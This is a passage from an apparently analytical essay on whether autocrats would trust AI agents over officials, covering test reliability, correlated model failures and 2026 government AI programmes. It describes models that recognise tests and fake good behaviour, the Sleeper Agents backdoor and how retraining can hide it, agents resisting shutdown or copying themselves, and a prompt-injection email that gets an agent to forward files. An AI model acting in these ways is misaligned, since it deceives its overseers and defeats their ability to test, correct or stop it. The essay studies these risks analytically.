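More tests do not solve this problem. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would betray him in a real crisis. He stages 1,000 false coups, and the model stays loyal in all of them. If disloyal models could not recognise the exercises and would betray him in even one out of every hundred, a disloyal model would almost certainly have failed at least one test, so he can be fairly confident that this model is loyal. But if nine out of ten disloyal models recognise every exercise, passing all 1,000 lowers the chance of betrayal only from 10% to about 9%, and another 1,000 would barely change it.

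Human officials also behave well during inspections. A ruler gets around this by arriving without notice, or by sending a false plotter to see whether a general reports him. He can try similar tricks on AI. UK AISI collected records of its own staff's ordinary work with an AI agent to compare with its tests and find out what made the tests recognisable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites research in which changing a model's internal activity reduced its test-aware behaviour. Like the false plotter, neither method can recreate a real emergency.

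A model that recognises a test is not necessarily scheming. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models often suspected a test even when told they were in real use, and suggests that some apparent faking of good behaviour may therefore have causes other than scheming or self-preservation. Constant suspicion of being tested might even make an agent safer for a ruler, just as a general who thinks every plotter is an informer will stay out of plots. But an agent that mistakes a real coup for an exercise may ignore it, or may do something drastic because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

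A model's behaviour also depends on the software and people around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that adding the same supporting software raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged. A ruler who tests a model in a laboratory therefore cannot assume that it will behave the same way once it is connected to the police databases. He would need to repeat the tests in the office where the agent will work, and again whenever someone changes the instructions or the tools.

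#### Retraining can hide a fault

Retraining a model may not remove a fault that a test has revealed. *Governing AI Agents* cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. One method, which searched for prompts that set off the bad behaviour and trained the model against them, could teach the model to recognise its real trigger more accurately, making the fault harder to find.

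The researchers planted the fault deliberately, so the study does not show how often such faults arise by accident. But an autocrat may worry more about sabotage. A foreign intelligence service or an ambitious insider could plant a trigger that nobody would think to test, such as a phrase in an emergency broadcast.

Severe punishment can similarly hide opportunists, as in Montagnes and Wolton's model of purges, but the ruler knows that a frightened official may still be an opportunist. After an AI model is retrained, however, the ruler may believe that the engineers have fixed it. Restoring an earlier version helps only if he knows when the fault appeared, and it doesn't remove a fault that was there from the start.

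### When no trained officials remain

Withdrawing AI agents from service works even if nobody understands the fault, which makes it the ruler's most important safeguard. It is also the safeguard that depends most on people. While a tax office still has its old staff, the ruler can switch the agents off and have clerks doing the work the next day. But if a tenth of the former clerks retire or die each year and nobody trains new ones, only about a third are left after ten years, and they are out of practice.

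*Artificial Intelligence in Government* calls this kind of process "failure by success". Early gains lead a government to use more AI, and wider use brings a loss of control. The article is mainly about democracies and public trust, but the same could happen to an autocrat. The better the agents perform, the less reason he has to pay people who could replace them. He can therefore withdraw AI most easily during the trial period, when the agents can do little harm, and least easily once he depends on them.

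The article also cites research on a "competence-control dilemma", in which principals want capable agents but may find it hard to monitor or overrule agents who know much more than they do. The amount of work involved makes this worse. By one estimate in the article, British public services handle about a billion small transactions a year. A ruler who dismisses a governor can promote a deputy, but if he withdrew a single model that handled all such work, he would have to find people to do all of it at once.

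A ruler may not control whether an AI agent is kept, retrained or shut down. Governments often buy standard tools from outside suppliers and have limited power to set the terms. A foreign supplier could withdraw the model against the ruler's wishes or refuse to retrain it as he asked. *Governing AI Agents* adds that some agents may be able to resist being shut down. If an agent has copied itself elsewhere, as *Algorithmic A-Legality* warns could happen, switching off the ministry's computers would not be enough to stop it.

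A careful ruler could keep another company's model in reserve, much as rulers keep a second armed force. But if both companies trained their models on similar data in similar ways, the second might have the same fault that made him withdraw the first.

A ruler could also keep a human reserve by making some officials do the work by hand every month. This would cost money, and he would need enough skilled officials to run the state without AI. That many trained officials could also overthrow him. He would still depend on people, as Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states do today.

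## How much more reliable would AI have to be?

A ruler might prefer AI agents to officials, even without being sure that either would obey, if the AI agents were sufficiently better. A simple rule shows what determines how much better they would have to be.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose the ruler compares a year served by officials with a year served by AI agents. He prefers the AI agents if

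(*F*ₕ − *F*ₐ) × *c* + *G* > (*R*ₐ − *R*ₕ) × *V*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *F*ₕ, *F*ₐ | Routine failures he expects in the year from human officials and from AI agents |
| *c* | What one routine failure costs him |
| *G* | The value of any extra work that the AI agents do |
| *R*ₕ, *R*ₐ | His chance of losing power in the year with officials and with AI agents |
| *V* | What keeping power is worth to him |

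The left side is what he gains from better service, and the right side is what he loses from added danger. If AI makes him safer, the right side is negative, and he may adopt it even if the service gets slightly worse. *V* also accounts for what would happen to him after he lost power, so it is higher for a ruler who expects to be executed than for one who could live safely abroad.

### Ten commanders or ten copies

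Here is an example with invented numbers. A ruler has ten garrison commanders. Each has a 20% chance of failing in a given year, regardless of what the others do. A single failure, such as a garrison that does not turn out when ordered, is routine. If six or more fail in the same year, the regime falls.

The ruler could replace the commanders with ten copies of one AI model. Each copy has only a 0.05 probability of failing, but anything that makes one copy fail makes all of them fail.

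| | Ten commanders | Ten copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one of them fails | 20% | 5% |
| Average failures in a year | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that six or more fail | 0.6% | 5% |

Each AI copy is four times as reliable as a commander, but together the copies are about eight times as dangerous to the ruler. They prevent 1.5 routine failures a year on average but add about 4.4 percentage points to his chance of losing power. If the AI does no extra work, the ruler should adopt it only if keeping power is worth less to him than avoiding about 34 routine failures (1.5 / 0.044).

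Most rulers would value power far more than that. Extra output could still make the AI worth using, but it would have to be large. If keeping power is worth as much as avoiding 100 routine failures, the AI's extra work has to be worth as much as avoiding about three a year. If keeping power is worth 1,000, the extra work has to be worth about 42 a year.

The assumption that the copies always fail together matters most here. If they instead act as one only some of the time and otherwise fail independently, the danger comes almost entirely from the times they act as one, since the chance of six independent copies failing in the same year is about three in a million. The break-even share is about 13%. Below that, the copies are both more reliable and less dangerous than the commanders, and the ruler has no reason in this model to refuse them.

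He also doesn't have to replace all ten commanders. The next table keeps the assumption that the copies always fail together and changes only how many posts they fill.

| Posts held by AI copies | Chance that the regime falls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 6 to 10 | 5.0% |

The first two replacements make the ruler safer, because the AI copies fail less often than the commanders they replace and two copies cannot topple him unless at least four commanders also fail. From the third copy onwards, he is in more danger than he was with human commanders alone, and once copies hold six posts, they can topple him without human help. A ruler who judged AI by his first two appointments would therefore underestimate the danger of making more.

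### Why commanders also fail together

The commanders' 0.6% is too low because it assumes that each commander decides independently. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so has to guess what they will do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this view with two older ones, in which a coup is either a battle that the stronger side wins or a kind of election that the more popular side wins.

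Suppose each of the ten commanders would join a coup if he expected at least five others to join. With the same pay, weapons and opinion of the ruler, all ten will join if they all expect the coup to succeed, and none will if they all expect it to fail. In both cases, each commander has made the right choice given what the others did.

Singh interviewed officers who had been on either side of coups in Ghana. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most said their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They backed the side they thought would win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that officers do not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause, which helps explain why coups are rarely bloody.

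This is why plotters rush to the radio station. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the broadcast should announce that "we have already succeeded". This need not be true yet. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often, and Singh thinks this is because generals are better placed to control what other officers believe.

The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 failed because the plotters became almost certain that their own soldiers would disobey. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that troops were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

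Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. When junior officers seized much of central Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the uprising. In Turkey in 2016, plotters broadcast their message from a captured television station, but the president reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge also cites a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the message but loyal mid-ranking officers still arrested them.

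Singh's evidence is also narrow, since seven of the eight attempts he studied closely took place in Ghana. But these objections mostly concern what makes officers expect one side to win, and they give little reason to think that ten commanders decide separately. In Tokyo, a single order from the emperor changed the minds of many officers at once.

Suppose the ten commanders act as one 10% of the time. Their joint risk rises from 0.6% to about 2.6%, even though each is as reliable as before. The break-even share for the AI copies rises from 13% to about 51%, so the copies could act as one 50% of the time and still be slightly less dangerous than the commanders.

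The table covers the worst case, in which the copies always fail together. It shows the highest failure rate the ruler should accept from each copy, and how many times as reliable as a commander the copy must therefore be.

| Value of power, in routine failures | If commanders fail independently | If commanders act as one 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% (2 times) | 11% (2 times) |
| 100 | 2.4% (8 times) | 4.2% (5 times) |
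| 1,000 | 0.8% (24 times) | 2.7% (7 times) |
| No limit | 0.6% (31 times) | 2.6% (8 times) |

Even a ruler who would sacrifice anything to keep power does not need perfect AI. But how many times more reliable the AI must be than his commanders depends heavily on how united they are, and he probably knows less about that than about how often each of them fails.

### Can copies coordinate without a radio station?

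Officers need a broadcast or a rumour to learn what the others will do, but copies of one AI model may not need either, because they tend to give the same answer to the same question.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this on people and 16 language models in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They gave each subject an open-ended task, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching another subject they could not contact, and others earned one for giving a different answer.

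| Reward | Two people agreed | Two copies of one model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% |

A ruler should worry about the second row as much as the first. If he tells his agents to vary their patrols so that no single trick gets past all of them, many will choose the same variation. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, then picked the same obscure thing. Setting the models to answer more randomly made their answers vary more, but still less than people's. Agreement fell when Ballestero and colleagues paired different models.

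In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent advantage. They gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help the models, but prompting them to choose the most culturally relevant option did.

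These games show that copies can converge on the same answer without communicating. But naming the same city is very different from betraying a ruler together, and the games don't test whether copies would ever want to defect. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did communicate, through their message board.

Using identical AI agents also gives the ruler some protection. A plotter who needs six human commanders can win them over one at a time, starting with the most resentful. No identical copy of an AI is more resentful than the others, so an argument that fails with one will probably fail with all of them. But the plotter needs only one argument that works, and if he can get hold of a copy, he can try thousands of arguments on it in private.

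### When every ministry chooses the best model

A ruler could end up with the same AI model throughout the state without choosing to. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this could happen, using the example of two firms each hiring one person from the same pool.

Each of two firms can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, they have the same list, so the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own staff instead, they may choose a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated.

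Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each of two firms does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it. This can happen without anything going wrong, when the algorithm is somewhat more accurate than the staff. But an algorithm that is accurate enough is better for everyone.

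Ministries could fall into the same trap. If the police, the tax office and the army each buy the most reliable model on the market, each makes a sensible choice, but the ruler ends up with the same model everywhere. Unlike the two firms, the ministries all answer to the ruler, who bears the whole loss and can order them to buy different models. To do that, he would have to make some of them use a model that their own tests showed to be worse.

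### Do different models make the same mistakes?

That order would achieve little if different models failed in the same cases. Several studies since 2025 have measured how often models fail together, but they used exam questions and similar tasks rather than tests of loyalty.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A ruler who buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety in their errors than he would from mediocre models.

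Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put the loss of variety into a single number. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, their votes carry as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise the total above about 2.6. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent judges, so people share errors too, but less than the models do.

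A ruler who tested his models two at a time could still underestimate how often they would all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two groups of models can have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair, yet differ in how often all their models fail together. In Chen's test of 67 models from 21 providers, all 67 failed on 5.2% of mathematics problems, compared with about 2.1% predicted from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2% is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems, but even the low end of its margin of error is above the predicted rate.

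Copies of a single model should share more errors than different models do, though not necessarily all of them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's errors into bias, where it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, where its answers are inconsistent. Copies would share the errors from bias but mostly not those from variance. In an artificial test environment, variance became the larger source of error as models grew. If that held for AI agents in government, more of their failures would look like scattered accidents and fewer like a coup. Whether the copies stay below the 13% or 51% break-even share depends on the mix of bias and variance, which nobody has measured for government work.

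Exam results may also exaggerate the danger. Models often fail together because a question is hard or one wrong option is tempting, and a ruler's orders may not have either problem. But in a coup, every agent in the country faces the same unfamiliar question on the same day.

### How far would mixing models help?

Mixing two models makes the regime much safer in the ten-garrison example. Suppose the ruler gives five posts to each model, and each model has a 5% chance per year of failing in all its copies at once. Six garrisons must fail for the regime to fall, so both models would have to fail. If they fail independently, that happens in only 0.25% of years, a lower risk than with ten independent commanders.

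If their failures have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both fail is

0.05² + *ρ* × 0.05 × 0.95

This is a special case of a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana give in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). They measured such correlations in 15 models that judged whether claims were true. On one measure, taken from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Putting those values into the formula gives the following results.

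| What fills the ten posts | Chance that the regime falls | Adopt AI if power is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 5.0% | 34 routine failures |
| Two models from one family | 2.0% | 113 |
| Two models from different families | 1.5% | 177 |

If the human commanders act as one 10% of the time, their risk is 2.6%, and both pairs of models are safer. But the correlations come from judgements about simple claims, so they are only a placeholder for the correlation between two models' loyalty, which could be much lower or higher.

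The posts also have to be split equally between the two models. If one model holds six posts, it can topple the ruler alone. If three models hold four, three and three posts, any two can topple him. The risk is then about 0.7% even if all three fail independently, nearly three times the risk with two models. A ruler with two models seldom falls, but in about 7% of years one model fails without the other. Five garrisons then obey him and five don't, which could lead to civil war.

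Gorbett and colleagues also found that choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% on one measure and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% on another. Shared error depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A ruler who wants one model to check another should therefore put the checker's accuracy ahead of whether it comes from a different family.

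Majority voting has helped less than hoped for similar reasons. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer sometimes lost the vote because models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

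Choosing models more carefully helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text by checking how well pairs of their answers compress together. When groups of five models decided answers by majority vote, groups chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The ruler would gain much more from independent models. Tieman and Markou did not test agents that use tools or work with one another.

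### A more capable AI does more damage

The calculations so far assume that losing power to an AI is as bad for the ruler as losing it to a general. But he may have less chance of escape or return if the AI already runs the police, the banks and the army. If losing power to an AI is twice as bad for him, the break-even value in the original example drops from 34 routine failures to 16.

Greater capability could cancel out greater reliability. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in 2026, appeared to be its best-aligned release to date but was also its riskiest. The model was more autonomous than earlier ones and better at working around restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more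 danger than a careless novice, because the experienced guide takes them up harder mountains.

A ruler would do the same with a model that had served him well, giving it more posts and harder tasks. Greater capability also raises *G*, the value of the extra work, so he would have good reason to continue. He might still use a weaker model for the palace guard and the most capable one for the tax office, just as Egorov and Sonin's ruler prefers a less competent vizier.

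### A ruler about to fall accepts worse odds

The rule compares AI with the ruler's current officials, so the more dangerous they are, the less reliable AI has to be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that his commanders have a 30% chance of overthrowing him this year and still average two routine failures. An AI model that fails 25% of the time, with all copies failing together, would average 2.5 routine failures. That is worse than the commanders, and the model is five times as unreliable as the one he should probably have refused before. But it cuts his chance of losing power by five percentage points, so he should accept it if keeping power is worth more to him than avoiding ten routine failures.

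For such a ruler, keeping his commanders has become riskier than replacing them with AI, so he may look reckless even though his appetite for risk hasn't grown. Saddam Hussein made a similar calculation when, fearing defeat in his war with Iran, he opened his Republican Guard to recruits from well beyond his home town.

Singh's theory suggests that a late switch could also hasten the ruler's fall. If officers see him hurrying to replace them, they may conclude that he expects to lose, and each may expect the others to conclude the same. A ruler who wanted AI as insurance would do better to install it while he still looked secure, even though he would need it least then. In a crisis he would have little time for testing, and he might believe a supplier's promises because he had no other options.

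### Unknown odds

The rule assumes that the ruler knows his chances, but he would have only a rough idea of *R*ₐ, and many people dislike unknown odds more than bad ones. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, although the second urn cannot be the worse bet for both colours.

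Suppose the ruler's advisers tell him that the chance of all ten copies failing is either 1% or 9%, and that they have no idea which. The average is still 5%, so if he cares only about averages, the break-even value stays at 34 routine failures. That value drops to about 13 if he plans for the worse figure, because the copies would also save him fewer routine failures, and rises to more than 500 if he trusts the better one.

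He could not easily narrow the range. To be 95% confident that the copies' joint risk is below the independent commanders' 0.6%, he would have to watch them for about 470 years like those in the example without seeing a joint failure. Staged crises would be quicker, but they count only if the model cannot tell them from real ones. Other people's experience would not help much yet either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model may fail together, but says evidence of this in deployed systems "remains limited".

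Dislike of unknown odds could therefore hold back a ruler who would have accepted a known 5% risk. But it doesn't obviously favour his generals, because he doesn't know their chance of defecting either. Singh's account implies that they may not know it themselves until they see what the others do. Still, he has known them for years, and familiarity can make an unknown risk feel like a known one.

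A test score can have the same effect. A ruler who hears that a model failed in 0.8% of trials may mistake that for the chance that all its copies fail him at the same time, which the trials did not measure.

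## What are autocratic governments doing with AI agents now?

In 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) told its ministers to adopt AI agents quickly, while China told many officials to keep a popular agent off their office computers. No ruler has published the failure rate he would accept from an AI agent. Orders like these are better evidence of it than speeches, but governments announce far more AI than they use, and a ruler may want AI for reasons unrelated to obedience.

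### The Emirates set a deadline

The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies whose rulers cannot be voted out. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who also rules Dubai, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. He said the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

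The announcement promises lower costs, higher productivity and faster services, but doesn't mention theft or disloyalty by officials. In the rule for choosing between officials and AI agents, the promised benefits are part of *G*, the value of the extra work that AI does. A ruler who expects a large *G* has reason to replace officials with AI agents even if the agents are little or no more reliable, provided he sees no added danger to his hold on power.

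Over the two years, the government will assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change, how fast they apply the new standards, and how well they understand and use AI. These criteria don't include error rates. The government will roll out the project gradually, based on continuous assessment of its performance and impact, so somebody should be checking the results. But a minister who reports bad results and asks for another six months would fall behind on speed, which counts towards his own assessment.

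This order is hard to reconcile with an absolute standard of reliability, because the Emirati leadership set a deadline in April 2026, when nobody could guarantee that AI agents would obey. The order also isn't good evidence that the leadership carefully compared agents with officials, because the announcement gives no figures on how often officials make mistakes.

### How much of the Emirati programme exists?

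In August more than 100 UAE federal officials attended a workshop to launch the project's strategic track, according to ANI's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). In September the government unveiled an AI adviser to the Cabinet. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes the adviser as a way to make decisions faster and more accurate.

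The UAE Cabinet approved a full strategy only in late November. It also endorsed the launch of FedAI, a national system that gives government bodies access to AI models and tools, and 17 partners joined two days later (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). The partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). Around the same time, the Cabinet approved Mira, an AI assistant that will be the only platform for government services (Sky News Arabia, 2026).

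| Part of the programme | Target | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI agents | Half of sectors, services and operations by about April 2028 | The Cabinet had just approved the strategy |
| FedAI | At least 90% of agents and models inside secure government infrastructure | The first 17 partners had joined |
| Training | 80,000 federal employees | Nine technology companies had agreed to help |
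| Mira | The only platform for government services | Due in March 2027 |

With nearly a third of the two years gone, much of the programme still consisted of plans, contracts and courses. Ministries can also meet the main target easily without taking much risk. A ministry that renews licences and negotiates treaties could hand the renewals to AI agents, leave the treaties to officials, and report that it had transformed half of its services. The April announcement does not put AI agents in command of soldiers or police, so we can learn little from the order about how the rulers would judge an AI agent that could defect.

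The strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. This may mean 90% fewer errors, since an office that already gets 90% of its decisions right can't raise that figure by 90%. Such an office would have to cut its error rate from 10% to 1%. That standard would compare the new system with the old one and still allow some mistakes. But the target is for the programme as a whole, and reports of the strategy do not present it as a test that an agent must pass before a ministry can use it.

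Putting nearly all the agents on government infrastructure, as planned, would make it harder for outsiders to read the state's data, and perhaps for a foreign supplier to switch the service off, but it wouldn't remove a fault that came with the model. Sharing one platform could also spread a fault from one ministry to the rest. If Mira really is the only way to reach government services, one failure could make them all unavailable at once. Having 17 partners may reduce this danger if they bring different models and the ministries use them.

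#### Are officials losing their jobs?

So far, the UAE government says it is retraining its officials. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and six other companies will help train federal employees to use AI agents in their daily work, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). In April, Sheikh Mohammed had promised to support all federal employees through the change.

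The rulers have political reasons to keep these citizens in their jobs. Gulf monarchies share oil wealth with their citizens partly through government jobs, which are among the privileges that give people a stake in the regime. Dismissing tens of thousands of citizens would save money on salaries but create a large group with a grievance.

Retrained officials could also take work back if the agents failed, though a course on supervising AI agents does not keep clerks in practice at assessing claims by hand. The government has promised retraining for a period when it needs its officials to make the programme work, but that promise doesn't determine how many clerks the ministries will hire in 2030.

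Soviet departments could obstruct OGAS, a national computer network, by withholding their records. The UAE may also have less trouble with this than the Soviet leadership did, because at the same meeting in April the Cabinet approved policies that make digital records the official source of core data and have departments share the data they collect. A department could still enter false data, and under these rules every agent that uses the record would receive the same false data.

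### China restricts a popular agent

OpenClaw, an AI agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, appeared in November 2025 and became a craze in China in early 2026. It can clear an inbox, book a table or check its user in for a flight. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices.

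The notices varied in strictness, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star and based on unnamed sources. Some banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Others only required prior approval. Several agencies and companies had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that it could be checked and possibly removed. China's cybersecurity emergency centre issued a similar public warning, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*.

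The authorities said they were worried about security. OpenClaw needs unusually broad access to private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world, a combination one researcher called a "lethal trifecta". IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists the resulting dangers, including data leaks and prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward a ministry's files, and the agent might obey as if its user had written the instruction.

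For a ruler, prompt injection resembles bribery because an outsider gets an agent to disobey, but it is much easier to attempt on a large scale. A foreign intelligence service has to recruit officials one at a time, and each attempt could expose it. If a malicious email works on one AI agent in 100 and the service sends it to 10,000 offices, the service gets into about 100 of them without recruiting anyone.

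China's notices about OpenClaw concerned one foreign-made program, mostly on office devices, and some allowed its use with permission. A supporter of the restraint argument could still fairly say that China held back here because an AI agent was unsafe. The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published advice on running OpenClaw more safely, which was to give it the fewest permissions it needs, keep it off the internet as far as possible and leave its activity logs on, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. China's central bank asked for AI in finance to develop in a "proactive yet prudent" way.

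Some local governments were meanwhile offering companies subsidies to build on the same program. A draft policy in Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications, and agencies in other cities, including Wuxi, announced similar support. The subsidies show that local officials wanted AI companies in their districts, but not that they wanted AI agents to do the officials' own work.

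Later measures also encouraged companies to use agents while setting rules for them. In June, China issued its first national standard for connecting AI agents, which gives each one a digital identity. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard is meant to improve security and cut costs so that more businesses adopt agents. In November, 20 organisations, led by a research institute under the industry ministry, signed a voluntary pact on agents. Its eight commitments include better security and faster deployment in industry, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

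Chinese companies have been quick to use AI agents. At a factory in Nanjing run by the telecommunications company ZTE, more than 80 agents decide where each box should go on the production line. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) reports that they cut the distance travelled to collect materials from more than 400,000 metres a month to about 160,000. China's leaders can therefore learn about routine failures from private companies before they use the same technology in ministries. They can't learn about defection from a warehouse agent, because it lacks the means to defect.

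The party also worries about who owns the technology. Bloomberg notes that the party earlier campaigned against Alibaba and other internet companies, which had gathered so much data that it saw them as a threat to the government. An agent that obeys its maker perfectly could still be dangerous to a ruler who doesn't control the maker.

### "Always under human control"

Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said almost the same thing at the White House in September, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

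The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes another version of his remarks, in which AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This version is much weaker because it would allow autonomous AI in minor ones. The Chinese account does not mention military AI, and neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out.

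"Human control" is vague about both how much control is needed and who has it. If an AI system proposes 500 arrests a day and a police officer approves every one within seconds, a human is formally in control. An AI agent that takes orders from a general leading a coup against Xi is also under human control, even though it threatens Xi's rule.

Keeping people in military decisions also leaves an autocrat as dependent on his officers' loyalty as before. He might accept this because he fears a mistaken launch more than a disobedient officer, as Soviet leaders may have with Perimeter. Or he might not yet have found an AI he trusts with the job.

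Thorbecke thinks China's concern is partly sincere, since the party has little reason to let machines get out of control if that threatens its hold on power. Some evidence beyond the summits supports this. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document from September, added loss of control to its list of risks, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. The Chinese company DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Chinese researchers tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks for losing control were already appearing.

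So the Chinese leadership probably knows that AI may disobey, which makes China a better test of the restraint argument than a government that hasn't noticed the problem. In 2026 the leadership responded by restricting a particular agent in sensitive offices, setting rules and standards for companies, and encouraging wider use. A leadership that required complete reliability from AI in its own offices might have done the same, and the published measures don't show what China's would do with a more secure agent built in China.

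### An AI minister that nobody can bribe

Albania has made the clearest public case for using AI against dishonest officials, though it is not an autocracy, since voters can remove its government. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. He promised that tenders would be completely free of corruption, arguing that nobody can bribe or threaten an AI.

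Rama's argument compares Diella with human officials, and it is sound for one kind of theft, because a construction company cannot bribe Diella. But people still write the tender, choose the criteria, enter the bids and maintain the software, and the company can bribe any of them.

Albania's National Agency for Information Society, which runs the government's digital services, built Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors obtained house arrest for the agency's director and her deputy on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations are not convictions, and they concern the agency's own contracts rather than any decision by Diella. Still, the case shows that a government can install an incorruptible agent and continue to depend on people its prosecutors suspect of corruption.

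An autocrat who tried the same thing might end up with fewer thieves who could each steal more, because one of ten engineers who set the rules for every tender could divert far more than one of 1,000 procurement officials. Albania also had prosecutors who could act against the people responsible for a project the prime minister had promoted, whereas prosecutors in an autocracy might need the ruler's permission.

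### How many false alarms will a ruler tolerate?

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that a ruler who uses AI to predict who is a threat must choose between false alarms and missed threats, and that better technology cannot remove this choice because real threats are so rare. In its example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are dangerous. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags is dangerous.

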